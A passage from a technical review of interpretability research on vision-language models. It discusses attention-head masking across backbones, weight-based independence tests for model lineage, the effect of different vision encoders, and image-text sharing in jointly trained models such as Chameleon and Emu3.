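score = (1/|Q|) × Σ α(t, j), summed over all t in Q and j in K

where Q is the set of answer tokens and K is the set of image tokens that overlap the true box. The researchers averaged this over 200 examples from RefCOCO, a standard collection of photographs with such descriptions. They then masked the 20 highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on other examples. As a control, they masked 20 random heads.

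| Model | Backbone | Accuracy before masking (%) | 20 random heads masked (%) | Top 20 heads masked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 |
| Magma-8B | Llama 3 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
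| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma 2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | DeepSeekMoE | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternLM2.5 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | GLM | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | Phi | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

In the four models studied most closely, the 20 heads are only 1.7–2.6% of each model's heads. Three of the eight backbones are each shared by two models. At a correlation of 0.9 between the two models, each pair counts as about 1.05 independent models, so the eleven models count as about 8.2 if the backbones are independent of each other.

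With the heads masked, Qwen2.5-VL still wrote valid boxes but put them in the wrong place, whereas removing the shared neurons in the study by Cui and colleagues apparently prevented usable answers. In the four main models, masking the same heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that don't involve boxes, by 13–22 percentage points on a counting test and 10–24 points on MathVista.

The random control could be stricter, because the top heads are mostly in the middle layers while the random ones can come from almost any layer. Some of the difference could therefore be due to the layers. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared similar heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with control heads from the same layers, and found that masking the control heads still did less damage than masking the retrieval heads.

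The effect of masking retrieval heads also depends on how researchers define them. When Park, Choi and colleagues masked the top 20 heads in Qwen3-VL, accuracy was 20.4% if they had scored heads by attention from the answer, and 51.1% if they had scored them by attention from the description.

### The same positions in models with the same backbone

Three pairs in the table share a backbone but have different vision encoders, projectors and instruction tuning. According to the lists that Park, Choi and colleagues published, 15 of the top 20 heads for RefCOCO have the same layer and head number in both models of the Qwen2.5 pair, and 18 do in the Qwen3 pair. Choosing the same number of heads at random in each layer would give only about 4 matches for the Qwen2.5 pair and 2 for the Qwen3 pair.

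The researchers also found the top 20 heads in one model and masked the heads at the same positions in its partner. Masking LLaVA-NeXT's heads in Magma cut accuracy from 68.8% to 0.0%, and masking Magma's heads in LLaVA-NeXT cut it from 85.8% to 5.8%. These drops are about as large as those from masking each model's own heads, or larger in Magma's case. Magma may have scored zero because it stopped writing valid boxes. The researchers checked the type of error only in Qwen2.5-VL, so their results don't rule this out.

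Magma and LLaVA-NeXT learned to process images in separate training runs, yet both depend on attention heads at the same positions. Heads have no natural order within a layer, so the matching positions are evidence that both models inherited these heads from the same text-trained weights. Those weights probably made the heads easy to use for processing images.

It is less clear what the heads did before visual training. They may not simply be text retrieval heads, because masking text retrieval heads reduced grounding accuracy less than masking these heads did in all four main models. One could examine the heads at the same positions in text-only Qwen3-8B, for example when the prompt describes several objects and asks about one of them.

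The study reports no experiment, in the main text or the appendix, that takes the head positions identified in one backbone and masks them in a model with a different backbone. LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2 would suit this test because their backbones, Llama 3 and Mistral, both have 32 layers of 32 heads. If lineage determines the positions, masking Idefics2 at the positions identified in LLaVA-NeXT should do about as much damage as masking random heads from the same layers. Far more damage would mean that either the architecture favours certain positions or the backbones are related.

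### What the recurrence across backbones shows

Finding visual retrieval heads on eight backbones is a different result from finding them at matching positions on one. If the eight backbones share no weights, inheritance cannot explain why all of them have these heads, and convergence becomes a serious possibility.

Some of this result is almost guaranteed, however. In these models, information from image tokens can reach the answer tokens only through attention, so some heads have to attend to the relevant part of the image. Masking the heads that do this most is likely to hurt performance in any model that can do the task. The more informative finding is that so few heads matter so much. The models could have relied on hundreds of heads, in which case masking 20 would have made little difference.

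The heads also seem to occur at similar relative depths. For RefCOCO, the top heads are in layers 14 to 20 of 28 in the Qwen2.5 pair and layers 17 to 24 of 36 in the Qwen3 pair. This similarity does not depend on how heads are numbered within a layer, so the two pairs could be organising the computation in a similar way.

But developers had trained all these backbones on text before connecting them to images. The result therefore shows at most that separately trained text models come to use images in similar ways, not that learning from images alone would produce the same heads. The models are also less independent than a count of their backbones suggests. InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, for example, have different backbones but the same type of vision encoder.

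### Retrieval heads in text-only models

The term "retrieval head" comes from research on text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a short passage, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question about it. When the model writes a token from the needle, a head gets credit if the input token it attends to most is that same token inside the needle. A head's retrieval score is the proportion of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

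The researchers ran about 600 of these tests on each model and averaged the scores. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered it much less.

Wu, Wang and colleagues then compared the scores of heads at different positions across models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, even after training for longer inputs or for chat, but below 0.1 between model families. They attribute this difference to the families' distinct pretraining recipes.

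The low correlation is not evidence that the families retrieve text differently, because the arbitrary order of heads could explain it by itself. The high correlation is good evidence of common descent. As with visual retrieval heads, a similar type of component appears across families, but its position matches only among related models.

Li and colleagues connect the text and visual results by comparing retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with those in the text-only Qwen3-8B. They scored each head by how much attention it gives from the question's tokens to the relevant evidence, then subtracted the attention it gives when the question is just "N/A", to remove attention the evidence would receive regardless of the question. Of the top 58 text retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top heads in Qwen3-8B, whereas random selection would give about 3. Visual training therefore left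 most of the text retrieval heads in place.

Within the vision-language models, some heads retrieved both text and images, while others retrieved mainly one or the other. When the researchers turned the text needle into a picture of the same words, the models mostly used their text retrieval heads. So the content of an image can affect which heads a model uses, even though all images enter through the vision encoder.

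### Checking that two backbones are independent

Two backbones with different names may still have the same origin. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a possible example in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, which studies InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two smaller models share one Qwen3 backbone, and the two larger models share another.

They gave the models several images and asked about the one that contained, say, a zebra. At the last mention of "zebra", they recorded which image each head attended to most. Head 10 in layer 21 was the most accurate in all four models, attending most to the correct image 87–92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. The same position is near the top of the lists that Park, Choi and colleagues published for both of their Qwen3-based models, although they used a different task and measured attention from different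 tokens.

The head scores of models with the same backbone had a correlation of 0.97, as one would expect from inheritance. But the correlations between the 4B and 8B models were just as high, between 0.94 and 0.98. Their lists of the top 100 heads had 75 to 85 heads in common. Random lists would share about 9, or roughly 20 if they were as concentrated in the middle layers as the real ones.

It would be very surprising for individual heads to line up like this if the 4B and 8B backbones had started from independent random weights. The high correlations alone are weaker evidence of a shared origin, because heads in the same layer may have similar scores in any two models. One explanation is that the two backbones have a common ancestor, or that Qwen's developers made one from parts of the other. Park, Yu and colleagues do not suggest this, and describe the result as stability across model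 sizes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which studies how to trace a model's lineage from its weights, lists Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as different sizes from one series, separately from pairs with a common base model. If the two backbones are related, the four vision-language models amount to little more than one independent case, rather than two.

A direct test of the weights could settle the question. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their method makes use of the arbitrary order of hidden units in a feed-forward layer:

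1. Pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once and making the total similarity as high as possible.
2. Check whether the pairs tend to have the same numbers. For h units, with dᵢ the difference between the numbers in pair i, the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).
3. Convert this into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

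If the models are independent, every order of the pairs is equally likely. With five units there are 120 possible orders, so all five pairs would have matching numbers by chance once in 120 cases. With thousands of units, even a moderate tendency for the numbers to match is practically impossible by chance. The test requires the training algorithm to treat all units alike, as standard algorithms do, but it makes no assumption about the training data.

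Zhu and colleagues tried their test for related models on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. These included pairs with Llemma, which had trained on another 750 billion tokens since its split from Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor Llama 2 than some unrelated models' predictions did.

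The tests also found relationships that are not apparent from the models' names. They confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B, and they matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had pruned them. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares its embedding layer and some attention weights with Mistral-7B despite having a different architecture, so two models can be related in only some of their parts.

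Matching units by number fails if someone has shuffled them or changed the size of the layers. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, whose results the model multiplies together. Zhu and colleagues handle these cases by pairing the units of two models twice, once with each set of weights. The two pairings agree if the models are related but not if they are independent. This version of the test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 independent pairs of models looked close to those of a valid test. It could compare Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, whose feed-forward layers have different widths. *Witness Overlap* (2026) examines which models descend from which within families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3.

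Passing such a test rules out shared weights but not shared training data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same text or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). They trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data order, and the tests correctly classified them as independent under this definition.

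Shared training data can still confound research on convergence. Two backbones trained on the same web pages might develop similar attention heads because of something particular to those pages. If one backbone was trained on the other's answers, it might also reproduce patterns that a model trained on other data would not develop. Researchers therefore need to compare the training data as well as the weights, which is much easier for models with published datasets.

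### Crossing lineage with modality

Once researchers have backbones that they know to be independent, they can vary lineage and modality separately. Consider the task of naming the third object in a row, which the model gets either as a written list or as a picture. The comparisons fall into four cells:

| | Same modality | Different modality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage | Picture circuits in two models built on Qwen3-8B | The list circuit in one Qwen3-8B model and the picture circuit in another |
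| Different lineage | Picture circuits in a Qwen-based and a Llama-based model | The list circuit in a Qwen-based model and the picture circuit in a Llama-based one |

The same-modality cells should also include list circuits, since the models might agree more about lists than about pictures.

Researchers could match heads by how much they attend to each object in the row or list, rather than by head number, and then subtract the similarity they would expect from a matched baseline.

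The numbers below are invented, and the similarity scores are corrected for chance. The effect of lineage is the average drop in similarity when lineage changes but modality stays the same, and the effect of modality is the average drop when modality changes but lineage stays the same.

| Invented similarity scores | Inheritance only | Convergence within each modality | Convergence across modalities as well |
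| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage, same modality | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same lineage, different modality | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Different lineage, same modality | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different lineage, different modality | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Effect of lineage | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Effect of modality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

In all three cases, a study of models on one backbone would find the same similarity of 0.60 between pictures and lists, so only comparisons between lineages can distinguish the cases. In the middle column, separately trained backbones develop similar circuits for pictures and similar circuits for lists, but the parts that pictures and lists share are specific to each backbone.

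The work on retrieval heads fills some of these cells. The pairs that Park, Choi and colleagues compared have the same lineage and modality. The partly shared text and image heads that Li and colleagues found belong in the cell for the same lineage but different modalities. The recurrence of visual retrieval heads across eight backbones is relevant to the cell for different lineages and the same modality, although nobody in that study measured how similar the heads were in function. None of these studies fills the cell for different lineages and different modalities.

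When models built on different language backbones are compared in pairs, the results are not all independent. Eight backbones make 28 pairs, for example, but each backbone appears in seven of them. Researchers could account for this by resampling whole backbones, rather than pairs, when they calculate uncertainty.

Even a high score in the last cell could arise without any learning from images alone. Qwen and Llama might develop similar list circuits from text, and the Llama-based vision-language model might then reuse its inherited circuit for pictures. If we treat the invented scores as proportions of a circuit that carry over, 70% of Qwen's list circuit would have a counterpart in Llama's, and pictures would reuse 60% of that. The resulting similarity would be about 0.42, not far below the 0.50 in the table. As long as every backbone in the comparison began with text, similar picture circuits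 may have originated as text circuits.

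## Changing the vision encoder

A vision-language model's encoder, like its backbone, may have been trained on language. CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned images, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and SigLIP2's training included writing captions. Training the encoder on captions could therefore explain why a backbone processes images with the components it uses for text.

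Some vision encoders learn without text. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million unlabeled images to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. BEiT and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Researchers can connect one of these encoders to the same backbone, train the projector in the same way, and check whether the model still processes images with the components it uses for text. If it does, the sharing does not depend on training the encoder on captions.

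The control does not remove language from the rest of the system. The backbone is still trained on text, and the projector usually learns by predicting captions. Words can even influence the encoder indirectly. BEiT was trained on ImageNet images without their labels, but people had collected those images by searching for nouns.

### One text model with three encoders

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) made the first clear use of this control in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They froze GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a matrix that maps image vectors into its input space, using captioned images from a set of three million. They did this with three frozen encoders: BEiT, which learned without language; NF-ResNet50, which learned to sort images into named categories; and CLIP. They also tested a version of BEiT trained further on category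 labels for the same images.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score on COCO | Visual questions, four examples given (%) | Captions that name the right animal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NF-ResNet50 with random weights | none | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | none | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet50 | category labels | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEiT with further training | category labels | 51.0 | – | – |
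| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59 |
| No image | – | – | 37.0 | – |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares more informative words with captions that people wrote. BEiT scored far above an encoder with random weights, so a text model can use image features from an encoder trained without language. But the encoders trained on labels or captions scored much higher than BEiT.

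BEiT and CLIP differ in architecture and training data, and CLIP's vectors are three times as long, which gives its matrix three times as many weights to train. The two versions of BEiT are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and a set of images. Training BEiT on labels closed 88% of the gap between it and CLIP.

The question-answering results are much weaker. GPT-J did worse with BEiT than with no image, and CLIP raised its score by only about 3 points. These experiments show that a frozen text model can describe images, but provide little evidence that it can reason about them.

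When BEiT's captions for photographs of 50 kinds of animal left out the right animal, they still tended to name a related one. Merullo and colleagues measured how close the named animal was to the right one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found an average similarity of about 0.8 for all three encoders. These averages cover only the failures, which were 87% of the photographs for BEiT and 41% for CLIP. CLIP probably failed on harder photographs, so the equal averages don't show that BEiT's features capture what an animal looks like as well as CLIP's do.

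### Captions or training data

CLIP also learned from far more images than many language-free encoders, so its advantage may not come from captions. To separate the effects of data and captions, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, which learns without captions, on the same dataset with the same architecture. They then built vision-language models with each encoder and tested them on 20 sets of visual questions. The two encoders classified ImageNet with similar accuracy, but the models with CLIP did better on questions that required reading text in the image, while those with DINO did slightly better on questions that depend mainly on visual detail.

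Comparisons of published encoders usually favour those that learned from captions. *LLaVA-MORE* (2025) reports that CLIP and SigLIP encoders consistently beat DINOv2 on two different backbones. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP2 in the first nine places. But *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) presents Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained without captions that matched SigLIP and SigLIP2 on visual questions, though it trailed SigLIP at a higher image resolution.

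Caption training is therefore useful but not necessary for good performance. But benchmark scores can't show whether the backbone uses the same components with two different encoders, because a model could answer equally well with either encoder while processing their outputs differently.

### What a linear map can show

Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models learn conceptually similar representation spaces. Their results fit this claim, but a linear map can succeed even when the two spaces have very different structures.

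Suppose an encoder represents n kinds of animal with unit vectors e₁ to eₙ, all at right angles to each other. Let tᵢ be an input vector that makes the text model name animal i. The matrix

W = t₁e₁ᵀ + t₂e₂ᵀ + … + tₙeₙᵀ

then gives Weᵢ = tᵢ for every animal, because eⱼᵀeᵢ is 0 unless i and j are the same. This works however the encoder arranges the animals. If it swapped the vectors for squirrels and whales, another matrix would work just as well. BEiT's vectors have 1,024 entries, which leaves room for 1,024 such directions.

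Real image features are less tidy, but the example shows that successful mapping mainly requires the encoder to separate the categories. It does not require squirrels to be closer to rabbits than to whales in both models. A stricter test would remove every squirrel image from the projector's training data and check whether the model can still name squirrels. If the two spaces had the same structure, a map learned from other animals should also work for squirrels.

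A poor result is also ambiguous. Merullo and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs and found that BEiT usually distinguished fine categories less well than the other two encoders. BEiT's low caption score may therefore be due to information missing from its outputs rather than a difference between their structure and the text model's.

### Neurons that turn images into words

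*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens inside the text model in the version of GPT-J connected to BEiT. The paper compares this setup to William Molyneux's 1688 question to the philosopher John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they already knew by touch. GPT-J had never processed an image and BEiT had never processed text, but the comparison is not exact because the matrix between them was trained on captioned images.

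The researchers looked for feed-forward neurons that contribute to a particular word in the caption, such as "horse". For neuron k and word c, they calculated

gₖ = Zₖ × ∂y_c/∂Zₖ

where Zₖ is the neuron's activation on an image patch and y_c is the model's score for the word. This works like attribution patching, but estimates the effect of switching the neuron off instead of giving it the activation from another prompt.

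Next, the researchers checked which words each neuron promotes. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's hidden state. Applying the logit lens to this vector gives a list of words that become more likely when the neuron is active. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the list includes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". They took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image and kept the ones whose lists were mostly English words, about half of the total. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

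These neurons also responded to the part of the image that showed the object. Across 12 kinds of object, the patches that activated them matched the object's outline better than the patches that activated random neurons from the same layers.

Zeroing up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring feed-forward neurons in GPT-J, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

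Some of this difference follows from choosing neurons with a large estimated effect, as in the ablations by Cui and colleagues. A stricter control would disable the top neurons for a different word, such as "bus", and check whether "horse" stays just as likely. The experiment does confirm that the gradient score identifies neurons with causal effects.

The neurons are multimodal in the sense that they respond to images and promote words. The experiments in the main text use only images as input, so they do not show whether unit 2019 also responds to a written sentence about horses. But GPT-J's weights never changed, so the neuron and the words it promotes must come from text training. This is a clear case of images activating a neuron learned from text, with a vision encoder that was not trained on captions.

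### Where the translation happens

Schwettmann and colleagues also argue that GPT-J, not the projector, translates images into language. They found the five words whose embeddings were closest to each projected image vector and used CLIP to rate how well these words matched the image. These words scored about 19.2 on average, the same as words chosen with random vectors. Words from the multimodal neurons scored 23.4, close to the model's full captions at 23.6.

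Other work supports a late translation even when the encoder learned from captions. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, froze CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, a small text model, and trained a linear projector between them. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a small number of features. These autoencoders had learned their features from the text model's activations on text. If V is an image token's hidden state and SAE(V) the rebuilt version, the error is

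‖V − SAE(V)‖²

A large error means the features the model uses for text describe the image token poorly. The error, the number of active features and the match between feature descriptions and image content all settled around layer 18 of 26. So slow translation isn't limited to encoders like BEiT.

But the answer depends on what researchers compare the image vectors with. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that word embeddings are the wrong comparison because they represent words without context. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each text model and stored hidden states from several layers. For each image token, they found the five most similar stored states. For example, an image token from a tower might match the stored state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

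They connected CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 to three frozen text models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3-8B), using the same projector design and training data each time. GPT-5 judged whether any of each image token's five matching words was related to the image. In most of the nine combinations, 60–85% of image tokens passed this test at every layer, including the input. DINOv2's tokens were consistently interpretable, although its captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for the other two encoders.

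The test is lenient, since a word counts even if it describes another part of the image. But Krojer and colleagues found that only about 12% of tokens passed early in training, when the projector had learned very little, so leniency alone does not explain the high scores. Still, a related word conveys much less than a full description. On images of printed text, CLIP's tokens matched the exact words in one example, while DINOv2's tokens matched general words such as "screenshot".

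At the input, image tokens were often most similar to text states from layers 8 to 16. This would explain why Schwettmann and colleagues found no match with word embeddings. The projector may produce vectors that resemble words the model has already processed in context, though neither study tested this for BEiT.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connected a much larger frozen text model, the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, to the vision encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6, through a projector with 50 million parameters. The logit lens matched patches showing a dog on grass to the word "dog" only from the middle layers. A Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's final score for each word, found "dog" from layer 12 of 78.

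Lee and colleagues conclude that the projector already delivers the concept and the text model only translates it into words. The Jacobian lens is weak evidence for this, because its scores reflect everything the later layers do. A high score for "dog" shows that the later layers would turn the vector into "dog", which would also be true if those layers did most of the recognition. Lee and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the projector's output, and it separated objects from the background almost perfectly, but telling a dog from grass is easier than recognising it as a dog.

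| Study | Encoder | What image vectors are compared with | First clear match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | BEiT | word embeddings | none at the input |
| Venhoff and colleagues | CLIP | features learned from text | around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 | words in context | at the input |
| Lee and colleagues | from Kimi K2.6 | the effect on the final word scores | layer 12 of 78 |

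These results are compatible if image vectors carry rough meanings when they enter the text model, and later layers turn those meanings into specific words. The projector learned from captions, so the results don't show that an encoder supplies word-like meanings by itself. When Krojer and colleagues trained a CLIP projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%. The remaining matches were mostly general words such as "upper". Much of the apparent agreement between images and language may therefore come from caption training, even when the encoder is language-free. Repeating this experiment with DINOv2 would test that directly.

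### Measuring overlap with different encoders

The closest test of whether shared machinery depends on caption training comes from Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*. For each kind of input to a frozen text model, they kept the 50% or 70% of weights with the highest scores on a measure called Wanda:

score of a weight = |weight| × size of the activations it multiplies

They then compared the sets of weights they had kept. With an image encoder trained on classification, the weights kept for image tokens and for captions had an intersection over union of about 0.65. The figure for two sets of image questions was 0.69, so changing the modality made little difference. In versions of LLaVA-1.5, though, the overlap was about 0.6 between images and text, compared with 0.95 between sets of images and 0.87 between sets of text.

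A high overlap is partly built into this measure. If two random sets each keep a share p of the weights, their expected intersection over union is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.33 when p is 0.5 and 0.54 when p is 0.7. The real baseline should be higher, because the size of each weight counts towards its score for both images and text, so a large weight is likely to end up in both sets whatever the input. Shuffling the activation sizes before calculating the scores would give a better baseline.

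Shukor and Cord also removed all the weights outside the set for one kind of input and tested the model on another kind. Performance usually fell only slightly when they kept 70% of the weights. The results were similar with MAE and CLIP encoders, which suggests that images and text can rely on largely the same weights without caption training. But a set that contains 70% of a model's weights is far too large to identify a reasoning mechanism.

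A more precise experiment would repeat the circuit comparison of Nikankin and colleagues with different encoders. Suppose a frozen text model shares 30% of its counting circuit between lists and pictures when the encoder is CLIP. If the figure were 28% with DINOv2, caption training would explain very little of the sharing. If it fell to 5%, caption training could be important, but the model might also use different components for pictures because DINOv2 supplies less useful information. Comparing only pictures that the model counts correctly with both encoders would reduce this problem.

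### Why the shared mechanism is still inherited

Even if the counting circuit were identical with both encoders, this could not show that learning from images alone would have produced it, because both models use the same text-trained backbone. If the backbone is frozen, every computation that images and text share inside it comes from its text training, because training on images never changes its weights. A new encoder can change which of the backbone's components respond to images, but it can't add new ones.

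A language backbone that can change during visual training could develop new mechanisms, but it still starts with weights learned from text. This was also true when Han and colleagues used DINOv2 and MAE as vision encoders.

Unit 2019 in GPT-J responds to horses and also makes words such as "ponies" more likely. BEiT may well contain a neuron that responds to horses, and finding one would show that training on images alone can produce a horse detector. But BEiT could not learn the effect on words, because its training contains no words.

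## Models trained on images and text from the start

Swapping the vision encoder leaves the text-trained backbone in place. A jointly trained model has no such backbone, because its main transformer learns from images and text from the start. If it uses one counting circuit for both lists and pictures, it can't have inherited that circuit from a model trained only on text.

Both kinds of input still pass through the same weights, though. If L_text is the model's prediction error on text and L_image is its error on examples with images, each training step changes a shared weight matrix W by roughly

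change in W = −η × (∂L_text/∂W + ∂L_image/∂W)

where η is the learning rate. A circuit that helps with both kinds of input gets reinforcement from both terms, and it also saves room. If counting takes 100 neurons, learning it separately for lists and pictures takes 200, and the model could have used the other 100 for something else. Two networks that train apart, one on images and one on text, have no such reason to end up alike.

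Sharing in a jointly trained model is therefore better evidence of convergence than sharing in LLaVA, but still weak. Suppose overlap would appear with probability 0.9 if convergence were true and 0.6 if it were false. Finding overlap would then raise the probability of convergence from 30% to 39%. Finding none would lower it to about 10%, because the model would have kept images and text apart even though training favoured sharing. (These numbers are again only illustrative.)

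### Checking the training histories

All of this depends on the model really having no text-only ancestor, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

The claim that Mantis-Fuyu has no text-only parent comes from Luo and colleagues, who describe Fuyu as trained on images and text "from scratch". They suggest that shared task representations can emerge regardless of how a model is initialized, because task vectors also transferred from text to images in Mantis-Fuyu. Adept AI's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* supports only part of their account of Fuyu. It describes an ordinary decoder with no image encoder, in which a linear projection feeds image patches straight into the first layer. It doesn't specify the starting weights or the training data. A decoder already trained on text could have the same architecture, so the model card can't confirm that Fuyu was trained on images and text from the start.

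Nikankin and colleagues write that Gemma 3's decoder was pretrained from scratch on visual prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that pretraining used a mix of images and text, and says the developers increased the number of training tokens to account for it. The report doesn't say how they initialised the decoder or when they added images to the mix. If they added images only after several trillion tokens of text, the decoder would have been a text model for most of its training, and the original confound would still apply.

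Language influences Gemma 3 in two other ways. Its vision encoder is a version of the caption-trained SigLIP, which Google DeepMind kept frozen while training the language model. The decoder learned by distillation from another model, which could pass on patterns it had learned from text. The low circuit overlap in Gemma 3 therefore does not isolate the effect of joint training.

The training histories of Chameleon and Emu3 look clearer. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) describes both as trained from scratch on images and text, and lists no text backbone for either. Both models use a VQ-GAN, an image tokenizer that turns a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary. Chameleon uses 1,024 codes per image. The transformer then predicts the next token, whether text or image code. The codes represent local visual features, unlike CLIP's vectors, which are trained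 using captions.

Some newer models have no vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines two such cases, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and a family called NEO. It measures how much a real image, compared with a uniform one, reduces a model's error on the accompanying text. The reduction was 0.53 to 0.76 nats (a unit of information) for Gemma 4 12B, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for the models with encoders and 0.19 for the older LLaVA-1.5. So a model can get a lot of information from an image without a caption-trained encoder. But as with Fuyu, the lack of an encoder doesn't show which weights a model started from. NEO's developers released versions from after pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, so researchers could look for the stage at which images and text begin to share components.

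### The narrow gate

Serra and colleagues compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models that started from text backbones: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. They had to adapt Emu3 first, because its developers had released separate versions for generating images and for understanding them. They briefly fine-tuned the image-generating version on questions, captions and instructions.

The researchers first ran 10,000 photographs and captions through the models and measured the cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer. In LLaVA, the median rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. In Emu3, it started at a similar level and fell to 0, and in Chameleon it stayed below 0.10. When the researchers grouped the vectors into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image vectors or only text vectors. In the late layers of the four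 text-initialised models, image and text vectors mixed.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if sharing weights were enough to make image and text vectors similar. It is consistent with the idea that the similarity in LLaVA comes from fitting images into an existing text space.

However, a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out shared structure. Suppose that every image vector is 3a + s and every text vector is 3b + s, where a marks images, b marks text, s stands for the content, and all three have length 1 and are at right angles. For an image and a sentence with the same content,

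cosine similarity = (s · s) / (√10 × √10) = 1/10

The image and text vectors have identical content, but their similarity is only 0.10. Subtracting the average image vector from the first and the average text vector from the second would reveal the match. This could explain why Wu, Yu and colleagues found that Chameleon's states were more similar for matching photographs and captions than for mismatched ones, even though images and text are far apart overall.

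Serra and colleagues found that in Chameleon and Emu3, much of the information that passes from image to text goes through the end-of-image token, a single marker placed after the picture. They tested this by zeroing the attention from text tokens to the marker. In a separate run, they blocked attention to the image tokens instead. The table gives the scores for answering questions (VQAv2) and writing captions (the other two benchmarks).

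| Model | What the text cannot attend to | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Chameleon-7B | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chameleon-7B | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Emu3 | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Emu3 | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
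| LLaVA | nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

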